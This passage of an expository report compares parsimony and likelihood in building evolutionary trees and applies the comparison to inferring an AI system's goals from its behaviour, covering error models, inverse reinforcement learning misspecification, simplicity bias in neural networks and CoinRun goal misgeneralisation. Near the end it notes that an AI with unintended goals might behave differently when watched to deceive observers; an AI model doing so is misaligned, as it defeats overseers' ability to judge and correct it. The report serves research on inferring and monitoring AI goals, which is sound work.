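S is the set of observed traits, T is a tree, r is the number of states each trait can take, n is the number of traits, and l is the smallest number of changes that could produce the traits on T. The left side is the probability of the traits on T when every rate is set to make that probability as high as possible. Since r and n are the same for all trees, a tree with fewer changes has a higher likelihood. *On the Quirks of Maximum Parsimony and Likelihood on Phylogenetic Networks* (2015) stresses that the theorem covers the whole ranking of trees, not only the best tree.

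The formula can be explained using a history of one trait with the fewest changes. Each branch without a change is given zero probability of change. Each branch with a change is given a rate so high that the trait is equally likely to end in any of the r states. The states at the two ends of such a branch are then independent, so these branches divide the tree into separate pieces, one more than the number of changes. All the species in a piece share a state, which has probability 1/r. A two-state trait that needs one change therefore has probability ½ × ½ = 1/4, and one that needs two has probability 1/8. Tuffley and Steel proved that no other choice of rates gives a higher probability.

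Parsimony still fails in Felsenstein's example despite the theorem, because likelihood under this model fails there too. In 1,000 traits with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the false tree needs about 56 fewer changes than the true one, so the formula makes its likelihood about 2⁵⁶, or 70 quadrillion, times as high. Adding more traits increases the support for the false tree. Steel (2009), in *Can we avoid 'SIN' in the house of 'No Common Mechanism'?*, proves that likelihood under this model is inconsistent for any finite number of states. With two states, no method is consistent for data from this model. With four equally interchangeable states, as in the simplest model of DNA, a consistent method exists, but it may need an extremely large amount of data.

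This happens because the model has so many adjustable numbers. According to Huelsenbeck and colleagues (2008), each extra DNA position adds 2n − 3 rates for n species, one for each branch of the tree. With four species, 1,000 positions require 5,000 rates, but there are only 4,000 observations to estimate them from. Steel doubts that William of Ockham would have found such a model parsimonious. He says its purpose was to prove the equivalence, not to describe evolution.

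Biologists disagree about how realistic the no-common-mechanism model is, in which each trait has its own probability of change on each branch. In 1981 James Cavender objected to giving all traits the same probability of change, since an insect species would then be as likely to lose its wings as a spot of colour. Farris later argued that a model with no common mechanism was general enough to capture the truth and therefore justified parsimony. But every trait has more time to change on a branch that lasts ten million years than on one that lasts one million, and the model leaves out this connection. The model also makes it hard to learn from one trait how much chance change to expect in another, which a biologist needs to know in Felsenstein's case.

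### How easily the agreement breaks

Small changes to the model end the agreement between parsimony and likelihood. Fischer and Thatte show this by capping the probability of change. Suppose each trait has three possible states and at most a 0.1 chance of changing to any particular new state on a branch. In one trait, A and B share one state and C and D share another. In three other traits, B and D share a state while A and C each have a state of their own.

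Those three traits need two changes on every tree, so they make no difference to parsimony, which uses the first trait to pair A with B. They do affect likelihood, because two changes could have produced such a trait in three ways if B and D are closest relatives, but in only one way if A and B are. With the best rates, each of the three traits has probability 0.0080 on the tree that pairs B with D and 0.0033 on the tree that pairs A with B. Together they favour B with D by a factor of about 14. The first trait favours A with B by at most a factor of 10, so likelihood pairs B with D. Requiring every trait to change at a steady pace through time, which biologists call a molecular clock, can also make the methods disagree.

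Parsimony and likelihood still partly agree under other conditions. Fischer and Thatte prove that if the ceiling is low enough for the number of species and traits, the most likely tree is always among the most parsimonious ones, though some equally parsimonious trees may be less likely. Steel and Penny (2004), in *Two further links between MP and ML under the Poisson Model*, prove the same when traits have enough possible states. With that many states, a change almost always produces one that never arose before, so two species rarely match by coincidence.

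Whether parsimony agrees with likelihood also depends on how we handle unknown rates. Sober illustrates this with a child who has inherited one copy of a gene in form A and one in form a. The mother may be AA, Aa or aa, and nobody knows the father's type. If we choose the father who makes the child's type most probable under each hypothesis about the mother, that probability is 1 for an AA mother, ½ for an Aa mother and 1 for an aa mother. If we instead average over possible fathers, assuming that people mate at random and that a tenth of the gene's copies in the population are a, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The first method cannot separate AA from aa, while the second strongly favours aa over AA.

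Tuffley and Steel chose the best rates for each tree. Huelsenbeck and colleagues instead averaged over the rates, drawing them all from one distribution. Steel reports that, for the same symmetric model, this gives exactly the same probabilities as making every branch the same length for every trait. Likelihood again favours trees that offer more ways of producing a trait, so it can rank trees differently from parsimony.

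### What parsimony assumes

Felsenstein proved in 1973 that parsimony and likelihood agree if evolutionary change is rare, and many biologists took this to mean that parsimony assumes rare change. Sober thinks they confused a sufficient condition with a necessary one. Rare change is enough to make the two methods agree, but an assumption of parsimony is something that must be true for parsimony to be legitimate. He compares the sentence "Jones is poor but honest", which assumes that poverty and honesty conflict. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that Jones is poor or that he is honest.

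Sober proposes that we need a standard for when parsimony is legitimate before we can identify what it assumes. His standard is ordinal equivalence with likelihood, meaning that the two measures rank every set of hypotheses in the same order. Fahrenheit and Celsius are ordinally equivalent, since whatever is hotter on one scale is hotter on the other. Parsimony's assumptions are then whatever must be true for it to rank trees in the same order as likelihood does.

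Tuffley and Steel's theorem provides a partial test of what parsimony assumes about evolution. Their model guarantees ordinal equivalence, so anything that ordinal equivalence requires must be true in the model. If the model does not imply a claim, parsimony does not assume it. The model allows high probabilities of change and any number of coincidental matches between species, so parsimony does not assume that change or coincidence is rare.

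The test can show that parsimony does not need an assumption, but not that it does. The model does imply that evolution is neutral, meaning that selection does not favour any state of a trait over another. Parsimony might need this assumption, or the assumption might only be a feature of this particular model. Sober leaves the question open.

Sober's conclusion is compatible with Felsenstein's because they apply different standards. Felsenstein asked what evolution must be like for parsimony to converge on the truth, and in his four-species example p² must not exceed q(1 − q). Sober asked what evolution must be like for parsimony to rank trees as likelihood does, and he denies that a legitimate method has to be consistent. But a biologist who wants the true tree gains little from learning that parsimony agrees with likelihood under a model that leads both to the wrong tree. The test shows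 that parsimony does not tacitly assume that change is rare, but it gives her no reason to trust parsimony when change is common.

### Ancestors under directional selection

Biologists also use parsimony to infer what ancestors were like when they already know the tree. Wayne Maddison showed in 1991 that a version of parsimony agrees with likelihood in this task if the traits are measured on a scale and evolve neutrally. Sober showed in 2002 that the two methods can disagree when selection pushes a trait in one direction.

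Suppose four populations of fish descend separately from one ancestor and have each lived in a different dark cave. Three are blind and one can see. A blind ancestor would require only one change, in the population that regained its sight, while a sighted ancestor would require three, so the most parsimonious hypothesis is that the ancestor was blind.

Now suppose that eyes are a disadvantage in the dark, so selection favours losing them. A sighted population has a 0.6 chance of going blind, and a blind one has a 0.01 chance of regaining sight. If the ancestor was blind, the probability of the observed pattern is 0.99³ × 0.01, or about 0.0097. If the ancestor could see, it is 0.6³ × 0.4, or about 0.086. The sighted ancestor has about nine times the likelihood, although it needs three times as many changes. Counting changes gives losses and gains equal weight, but here three losses are more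 probable than one gain.

A biologist could count regaining sight as a larger change than losing it, and parsimony would then choose the sighted ancestor. Velasco points out that counting all changes equally is itself a choice of weights, and needs as much justification as any other. For example, the number of limbs is a better guide to an animal's relatives than the number of teeth, which is a better guide than the number of hairs. But to set such weights, a biologist needs some of the knowledge about evolution that parsimony was supposed to make unnecessary.

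### Two processes that look like another tree

In Felsenstein's example, the data contain enough information to find the true tree, but parsimony picks the wrong one. In other cases, the data lack that information. In *Phylogenetic mixtures on a single tree can mimic a tree of another topology*, Matsen and Steel (2007) mixed traits that evolved on the same tree but with two different sets of branch lengths. They proved that the mixture can produce exactly the same frequencies of trait patterns as a single process on a different tree.

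The two sets of branch lengths could belong to two genes. In the following example, each gene contributes half of the traits, and both genes evolved on the tree that pairs A with B. The numbers are probabilities of change, rounded to three places.

| Branch | Gene 1, pairing A with B | Gene 2, pairing A with B | One process, pairing A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.329 |
| To B | 0.460 | 0.100 | 0.330 |
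| To C | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| To D | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| Middle | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.017 |

The combined genes and the single process produce every pattern at the same frequency. In both, 9.0 percent of traits pair A with B, 5.3 percent pair A with C and 4.9 percent pair A with D. Parsimony groups A with B in both cases, which is right for the two genes and wrong for the single process. Likelihood with one set of branch lengths groups A with C in both cases, so it is wrong about the two genes, even though its model fits their traits perfectly. No method that uses only the frequencies can be right about both. If either history is possible, the tree is unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data is enough to determine it.

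A biologist who knows which traits came from which gene can analyse the genes separately, which may remove the ambiguity. *Mixed-up trees* (2007) proves that, for two-state traits, a mixture of two sets of branch lengths can imitate only trees that are one small rearrangement away from the true one. This includes every false tree for four species, but very few for fifty. *When Do Phylogenetic Mixture Models Mimic Other Phylogenetic Models?* (2012) adds that, in models with the four letters of DNA, a mixture of two or three processes cannot imitate a single process on another tree unless some branches have zero length. However, if rates can vary between two-state traits without restriction, every fully resolved tree can produce the same data, according to a 1994 result that Steel describes.

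### Comparing trees under several models

Since nobody knows the true evolutionary process, Sober advises biologists to try several process models and check whether the same tree comes out best under each. His example is the relationships among humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. One simple model assumes that all changes in DNA happen at the same rate. A slightly more complex one uses separate rates for two classes of change. Less restrictive models let rates vary between branches and between positions in the DNA.

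A biologist can combine each tree with each model and score every combination, for example by Akaike's criterion. If the tree that pairs humans with chimpanzees appears in all of the best-scoring combinations, the conclusion does not depend on choosing one of those models. If the best-scoring tree changes from model to model, the conclusion depends on an assumption about the evolutionary process, and the biologist can look for evidence about that assumption.

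Adding more and more permissive models to the comparison does not always improve it. In the most permissive model Sober considers, every possible change has its own rate, and each tree can give the data a probability of 1. This model is almost certainly true, like the model with a separate bias for each penny, but we cannot use its likelihoods to choose between trees.

The models may also share a mistake. In the example with two genes, every model that assumes one set of branch lengths could favour the same false tree. Sober himself, writing with the biologist Steven Orzack, has questioned how a conclusion gains support by following from several false models. Agreement among models is more convincing when they differ in the assumptions that could plausibly produce the wrong answer. For a tree with two suspiciously long branches, that means including models that let those branches evolve faster.

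Most biologists now build evolutionary trees with explicit process models. Velasco wrote in 2013 that likelihood had become the most frequently used method, and Lam described it in 2021 as perhaps the most widely used statistical method. Bayesian methods entered the field in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* mentions studies of the spread of COVID-19 among the recent uses of such trees.

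Parsimony still has defenders, especially for anatomical traits, whose evolution is harder to model than that of DNA. Goloboff, Torres and Arias (2018), in *Weighted parsimony outperforms other methods of phylogenetic inference*, argue that a version that gives traits different weights does better than other methods under models suited to anatomy. Many biologists run several methods, publish all the results, and treat agreement between parsimony and likelihood as extra evidence for a tree. That agreement adds little when both methods pair the same long branches, since parsimony would probably have paired them even if they weren't closely related.

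## When the simplest goal is also the likeliest one

Counting changes in the same way led biologists to the right tree under some models of evolution and to the wrong one under others. In *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober concludes from such cases that when parsimony counts, "it counts because it reflects something more fundamental". Simplicity can matter only by affecting a hypothesis's prior or its likelihood. Whether it does depends on facts about the subject, and the facts that justify parsimony in one field may be unrelated to those that justify it in another.

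This gives a fourth view about goals. On this view, we should believe that a system has the simplest goal that fits its behaviour only to the extent that a credible account of how it produces that behaviour makes this goal more probable than its rivals.

Sober uses the musk ox to show how simplicity can work through the prior. When wolves attack, adult males form a ring around the females and young. Some biologists thought this had evolved because herds that did it outlasted herds that did not. In 1966 George Williams proposed the simpler explanation that each animal looks after itself. The males are large enough to face a wolf, and the others run for cover behind them. Both explanations account for the ring equally well, so Sober concludes that Williams must have been relying on a prior. Selection between groups needs special conditions, such as groups founding new groups quickly enough,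 and Williams thought these were rare. Once biologists find those conditions in a particular species, their general rarity is no longer a reason to prefer his explanation there. Similarly, it may be a fair prior that few robots seek their chargers for their own sake, but it stops mattering to an owner who learns that the manufacturer rewarded this robot for staying charged.

### A hundred choices

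Simplicity can also matter because the simpler hypothesis has a higher likelihood, meaning it makes the observations more probable, as it can when biologists compare evolutionary trees. Sober was not writing about machines. The application to AI goals below is this report's own argument, not a finding from the literature, so it should be judged by its arithmetic.

An observer can ask how often an AI system must have erred if it has a given goal, much as a biologist asks how often a trait must have changed if a given evolutionary tree is correct. Instead of a model of evolution, the observer needs an error model, which is the part of the planner that determines how often and in which situations the system fails to do what its goal recommends.

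Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between the dock and the charger 100 times. In 40 of these choices the aisles are clear, and it goes to the dock 38 times and the charger twice. In the other 60 the aisles are crowded, and it goes to the charger 54 times and the dock 6 times. For simplicity, let "near the charger" now mean at the charger, so that each goal always predicts the same destination. "Deliver" then has 56 exceptions and "stay near the charger" has 44, so an observer who counts exceptions will choose the latter.

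If a goal has k exceptions in n choices and the robot errs at a constant rate e, the likelihood of that goal is

eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Nobody knows the error rates, so the observer can do what biologists often do and give each goal the rates that make the behaviour most probable. The result depends on which rates the error model allows.

| Error model | Best rates for delivery | Best rates for the charger | Favoured goal after 100 choices | After 10,000 choices |
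|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rate for each choice, at most ½ | ½ on 56 choices, 0 on the rest | ½ on 44 choices, 0 on the rest | Charger, 4,096 to 1 | Charger, about 10³⁶¹ to 1 |
| One shared rate, at most ½ | 0.50 | 0.44 | Charger, about 2 to 1 | Charger, about 2 × 10³¹ to 1 |
| One rate for clear aisles and one for crowded, no limit | 0.05 clear, 0.90 crowded | 0.95 clear, 0.10 crowded | Exact tie | Exact tie |
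| Two such rates, at most ½ in clear aisles only | 0.05 clear, 0.90 crowded | 0.50 clear, 0.10 crowded | Delivery, about 400 million to 1 | Delivery, about 10⁸⁵⁹ to 1 |
| Two such rates, at most ½ in both kinds of aisle | 0.05 clear, 0.50 crowded | 0.50 clear, 0.10 crowded | Charger, about 10 to 1 | Charger, about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 |

When each choice has its own rate, the best rate is 0 wherever the robot does what the goal predicts and ½ wherever it does not. Each exception therefore halves the likelihood. The charger has 12 fewer exceptions, so its likelihood is 2¹², or 4,096, times as high. Under this model, ranking goals by likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by fewest exceptions, whatever the record contains. The model is the counterpart of Tuffley and Steel's, in which every trait has its own rate on every branch.

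Counting exceptions does not require this model, though, because any known error rate below one half gives the same ranking if it applies equally to every choice. At a rate of 0.1, each exception divides the likelihood by nine, so the charger is favored by 9¹² to 1, or about 280 billion to 1. Averaging over unknown rates can make parsimony and likelihood disagree on trees, but they still agree here. If each choice has its own rate, and every rate from 0 to ½ is equally probable, each exception divides the likelihood by three and the ranking stays the same.

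With a single unknown error rate, the charger's advantage almost disappears. The robot would have to err on 44 percent of its choices if it wanted the charger, and choose at random if it wanted to deliver. Neither goal explains much of its behavior, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other.

The two hypotheses tie when the error rate can take any value and can differ between clear and crowded aisles. For example, a robot might go to the dock on 95 percent of clear trips and 10 percent of crowded ones. Its goal could be to deliver, with errors on 5 percent of clear trips and 90 percent of crowded ones, or to reach its charger, with errors on 95 percent of clear trips and 10 percent of crowded ones. Both hypotheses give every possible record the same probability, so more trips of the same kind can't distinguish them.

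Limiting the error rate in clear aisles breaks the tie. The delivery goal still fits perfectly, but under the charger goal the 40 clear trips can now only be coin tosses. Assuming only that the robot is competent when nothing is in its way therefore favours the delivery goal by 400 million to 1, even though it has more exceptions. The opposite assumption, that the robot is competent only in crowds, would favour the charger goal by about 4 billion to 1. Most people would find the first assumption more reasonable, but they would be relying on their knowledge that crowds make driving harder, not on simplicity.

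If the limit applies in both kinds of aisle, each goal predicts no better than a coin toss in one of them. The charger comes out ahead because this affects 40 trips under the charger goal and 60 under delivery. The exception count gives the same result, but only by luck. Suppose the robot had gone to the dock on all 40 clear trips and to the charger on 51 of the 60 crowded ones. Delivery would have 51 exceptions and the charger 49, yet the same error model would favour delivery by about 100,000 to 1.

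Collecting more data widens the disagreement between the error models. If the proportions stay the same over 10,000 choices, every ratio in the table is raised to the hundredth power. An observer who assumes one shared rate goes from a weak hunch to near certainty without having learned whether the rate is shared. If the robot in fact wants to deliver and gets lost in crowds, all three error models that favour the charger are positively misleading, meaning that more data strengthens their support for the wrong goal. If it wants its charger and something draws it to the dock when the aisles are clear, the model that favours delivery is positively misleading instead.

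### Testing the error model on the record

The record does contain some evidence about the error model. Sober advises biologists to score each combination of a tree and a process model, and an observer can do the same with goals and error models. With one shared error rate, the charger goal scores −69.6 by Akaike's criterion and the delivery goal scores −70.3. With two unrestricted rates, either goal scores −29.4. The gap of about 40 points is strong evidence that crowding affects the robot's behavior, whichever goal it has.

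The scores do not favor either goal. Delivery with competence assumed in clear aisles also scores −29.4, so delivery appears in two of the three best combinations. This count does not favor delivery, because adding the opposite assumption, competence only in crowds, would put the charger among the best combinations twice as well.

The two-goal hypothesis, that the robot tries to deliver when the aisles are clear and to avoid people when they are not, has only 8 exceptions. With a single error rate of 8 percent, it scores −28.9. The half-point difference between this score and that of the hypothesis with one goal and two error rates is far too small to decide between them. An observer who wants to choose the simpler hypothesis has to decide whether an extra goal or an extra weakness is the greater complication.

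### What happens when IRL assumes the wrong errors

The same problem arises when researchers infer what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that treats mistakes as random implies that this person prefers doughnuts and chose the café by mistake, which is also the explanation with the fewest exceptions. But people give in to temptation systematically. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Someone like this may set out for the café but go into the doughnut shop when they pass it.

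When Evans and colleagues allowed for such temptation, the probability that the person preferred the café was 0.59. That only slightly favors the café, but the probability rises if the observer thinks large random errors are less likely. They also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, and the participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The participants had already seen two trips that suggested a liking for the café, so they had evidence about the goal beyond the puzzling walk itself.

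In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans show how confidence in a wrong answer can grow. In their example, a woman has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. If a model assumes that she plans well apart from random noise, each day of waiting is further evidence that she does not care about the paper, and after six days the model gives this a probability close to 1. The probability never gets that high in a model that allows for procrastination. When she finally writes the paper, the first model's estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began, because only a great deal of noise can now explain why she waited and then wrote it.

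They also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts their behavior on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who knows the real goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer days correctly, so choosing the goal that predicts best would mean choosing the wrong one.

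An observer can be wrong about some features of a system's errors and still infer which acts best serve its goal. IRL methods often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an act is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the act can lead to and β sets how reliably the system picks better acts. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove when a method based on this assumption still finds a reward with the right best acts. The condition is that, in every situation, the real system takes its best act more often than any other. With two acts, this means an error rate below one half in every situation. A robot whose goal is to deliver but which reaches the dock on only 10 percent of crowded trips fails the condition.

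If the only mistake is in the noise parameter β, the consequences are mild. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this mistake only rescales the reward. If β is half what the observer assumes, the system will seem to care half as much about everything, but its priorities will look the same.

Other mistakes can do far more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies alike. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they call very large. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

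These are worst cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give reasons for more optimism in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that small errors in a model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but their example requires a bias that affects exactly the recorded actions. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the mismatch between real and assumed behaviour. Roughly, the condition rules out people who become less inclined to choose chocolate as they like it more. In simulations and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

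Both results are sound, but the optimistic one helps little with the robot. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single reward if the error model were right, whereas Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. The bound is also proportional to the mismatch between the error model and the robot's behavior, so it guarantees little when the mismatch is large. Here it is large, because the model caps errors at 50 percent and the robot errs on 90 percent of its crowded trips.

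The kind of error seems to matter most. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behaviour and found that assuming the wrong kind did much more harm than any differences among the kinds. In one of its examples, a person looks only four steps ahead and walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one is farther away than that. An observer who assumes the person's errors are random concludes that the better reward cannot be worth much more to this person.

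Even a chooser who is usually right can mislead an observer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare answers written by AI systems. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent and B to C 88 percent, perhaps because C's faults are easier to notice beside B than beside A. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the standard method ranks B above A because it assumes that the error rate depends only on the difference in value. Skalse and Abate's condition does not apply here, because it requires that the assumed model can reproduce the behaviour exactly, and no single scale of values produces these three percentages under that model.

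More votes would not correct the ranking. Xing also proves that votes alone cannot separate what people value from how closely they looked and what they choose by default. This is the same kind of exact tie as the robot's.

### When to trust the goal with fewer exceptions

The goal with fewer exceptions is also the more likely one if errors are independent, equally probable at every choice and less common than correct acts. The observer does not need to know the exact error rate. If error rates differ between situations, counting exceptions can still identify the more likely goal, but the observer has to check the result against a model that includes those differences.

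How well AI systems meet these requirements is an empirical question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into bias (consistent errors) and variance (errors that change from one attempt to the next). Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The leading models in these tests dated from 2025, and newer ones may err differently.

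Scattered errors help an observer who counts exceptions, because they are less likely to outnumber the correct act in any one kind of situation. But Hägele and colleagues could separate bias from variance only because they knew the right answer to each task. An observer who does not know the robot's goal cannot tell which of its errors are consistent. If the target is the dock, variance makes up 95 percent of the robot's squared error in clear aisles and 10 percent in crowded ones. If the target is the charger, the figures are 5 and 90 percent.

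The error model therefore needs support from outside the record. The best source would be similar systems whose goals are known. If the manufacturer has programmed other robots of this model to deliver, the owner can find out how often they end up at the charger when the aisles are crowded. Similarly, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested their method on simulated pedestrians whose desires and beliefs they had set themselves, so they could check its answers. Without such knowledge, they argue, nobody can tell whether a method has found a mental state or only something correlated with it.

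Testing a system's abilities can also help. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, so they tested their maze agent's basic skills before judging what it was trying to do. If the robot cannot get through a crowd to the dock even under remote instruction, its 54 trips to the charger in crowded conditions are little evidence of its goal.

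The observer must also know what the robot could do and what it could see. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly believes an agent could have taken an action may conclude that the agent strongly wanted to avoid it. If a safety system locks the route to the dock in a crowd, the robot isn't choosing the charger over the dock when it goes to the charger. A person who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may look like someone who wanted a walk.

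Finally, the conclusion should hold under every error model that is credible for the system, and the conclusion about the robot does not. Someone who prefers the charger as the robot's goal because it leaves fewer exceptions should be able to explain why the robot would be as likely to go wrong in an empty aisle as in a full one.

### Warning signs

Clustered exceptions are the clearest sign of trouble. Of the 56 exceptions to delivery, 54 happened in crowded aisles, and of the 44 exceptions to the charger goal, 38 happened in clear ones. Errors that were equally likely everywhere would hardly ever cluster this way. The observer should then look for a weakness or a further goal specific to that kind of situation.

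Observers should also be suspicious when the best-fitting error rate sits at its limit. In the table, delivery's rate is 0.50 whenever the model caps the error rate in crowds at that value, so the observer's assumption has set the number, not the robot's behaviour. Observers should be equally suspicious of a verdict that grows more certain while the fit stays poor. After 10,000 choices, the model with one shared rate gives the charger a probability of almost 1, though it still counts 44 percent of the robot's acts as mistakes.

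Inconsistent comparisons can show that an error model is bad even when the goal is unknown. The method Xing examines measures the strength of each preference by its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C should add up to those for A over C. In Xing's example, they add up to six times as much. Xing found such inconsistencies, larger than chance would explain, in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems' answers.

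Apparent errors may also disappear when the observer learns more about what the system saw. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions optimal. A doctor's decision may look wrong only because the record leaves out something the doctor noticed at the bedside. If a small and plausible change to the record would remove most of the apparent errors, the observer should question whether the record is accurate and complete before questioning the proposed goal.

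Observers who know that different parts of the record have different errors can fit those parts separately. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. It asks the person for more demonstrations that attend to neglected features, then fits a separate pattern of attention to each set and a single reward to both. This works because the researchers know which demonstrations followed their request, whereas the warehouse owner has no comparable label for the robot's lapses.

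### Where the comparison with trees fails

The limit of one half is better justified in biology. In the simple models used by Felsenstein and by Tuffley and Steel, a trait with two states switches back and forth at random, and however long this continues, the chance that it ends in a different state never exceeds one half. No such limit applies to a planner. A fault can send a robot the wrong way nearly every time, and in the extreme case, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner always does the opposite of what would increase its reward.

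Biologists also choose from a fixed set of possible trees. For three species, there are only three trees in which each ancestor splits in two, and one of them is correct if the species evolved by such splits. But nobody can list every goal a robot might have. Unlike the trees in these models, goals can be blended, and if a goal is only a summary of behaviour, there may be no true goal to find.

The robot's choices are less independent than biologists usually assume traits to be. The same software produces all of them, so a single fault may be responsible for all 54 crowded trips to the charger. If the observer counts each fault once, the delivery goal requires nine exceptions: one fault in crowds, six crowded trips on which that fault did not operate, and two slips in clear aisles. The charger goal also requires nine: one fault in clear aisles, two clear trips on which that fault did not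 operate, and six slips in crowds. Counting causes instead of acts therefore turns a lead of 12 exceptions into a tie.

Unlike the species that biologists study, an AI system might adjust its behaviour to deceive an observer. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unintended goals could behave well, or fail a safety test, when that serves its purposes. Its error rate would then depend on who was watching, so an error model fitted to supervised trips could be accurate for all of them and still be wrong about the first unsupervised trip.

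Smith and colleagues point out that we know roughly what drives an animal, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. They add that we can use this knowledge to work out what the animal believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so an observer has to infer them together, along with the error rates, from the same behaviour. Any independent evidence would have to come from the model's internal workings or from what is known about how its developers trained it.

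## Whether training gives AI systems simple goals

Even when developers cannot tell what goal a system has, they know roughly how they trained it. If that training tends to produce simple goals, an observer who picks the simplest goal is relying on a fact about how the system was made, and not only on a preference for short explanations. The four views differ on whether training supports this inference. People who trust simplicity expect training to produce simple goals. People who think simplicity cannot separate goals from mistakes may grant that trained behaviour is simple and still deny that this reveals the goal behind it. Those who attribute no goal until the evidence requires one may expect training to produce habits rather than goals. On the fourth view, the answer depends on how training works and which measure of simplicity it favours.

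### Why networks learn simple functions

A neural network calculates its outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes these until the outputs match a set of examples. Networks often have more parameters than there are training examples, so they could match the examples in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated why trained networks usually avoid those failures.

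They started with functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so anyone can write such a function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ of these strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Mingard and colleagues measured each function's complexity by how well a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the one behind zip files, could compress its string. This is a practical substitute for description length. They then gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time, before any training. The probability of a function f fell with its complexity K(f) roughly as

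P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

Each extra bit of complexity therefore halves a function's probability, much as in Solomonoff's universal prior, though nobody designed the network to work this way.

Mingard and colleagues then trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got them all right, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better on the test than guessing. The network did far better than guessing when the true function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, they weakened it by starting from larger random parameters, and the network did much worse on the simple functions. They saw a similar pattern in larger networks trained on two standard image datasets.

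This is good evidence because the experiment varied the suspected cause and the result changed with it. It also bears on inferring a system's goals. All the functions that fit the training examples have the same likelihood, so only the network's prior can favour one over another. Likewise, if two goals would both have earned a perfect score in training, some prior of this kind must determine which one the system ends up with.

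But the function a network computes corresponds to a policy, and a simple policy is different from a simple goal. A robot that always turns left has a very simple policy and perhaps no goal, while a chess program has a simple goal and an extremely complicated policy. The five pairs of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument produces for the warehouse robot all share one policy, so a bias towards simple policies cannot favour one pair over another. The bias does count against policies full of arbitrary exceptions, such as delivering every box except those that arrive on the ninth of the month. Mingard and colleagues also studied fairly small networks that sort inputs into classes. They think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training algorithm introduces.

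A preference for simple functions can also lead to a function that is too simple. In the experiment with binary digits, the function the network learned most often was usually simpler than the true one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature that will not work elsewhere. If so, simplicity could be a good guide to what a system learned in exactly the cases where the simple solution is not the one its developers wanted.

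### The agent that kept running right

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned a reward only for touching the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but does not pursue the intended goal.

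Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin on 59.13 percent of them. A program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it on 55.50 percent, and the trained agent's small lead could easily come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

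An observer who predicted the simplest goal might have been right or wrong here, depending on how they measured simplicity. Running right requires no concept of a coin, and *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Yet most people who watched the training levels would have said that the agent wanted the coin, because it is a single familiar object and the level ends when the character touches it. People can describe that goal briefly because they already have the concept of a coin.

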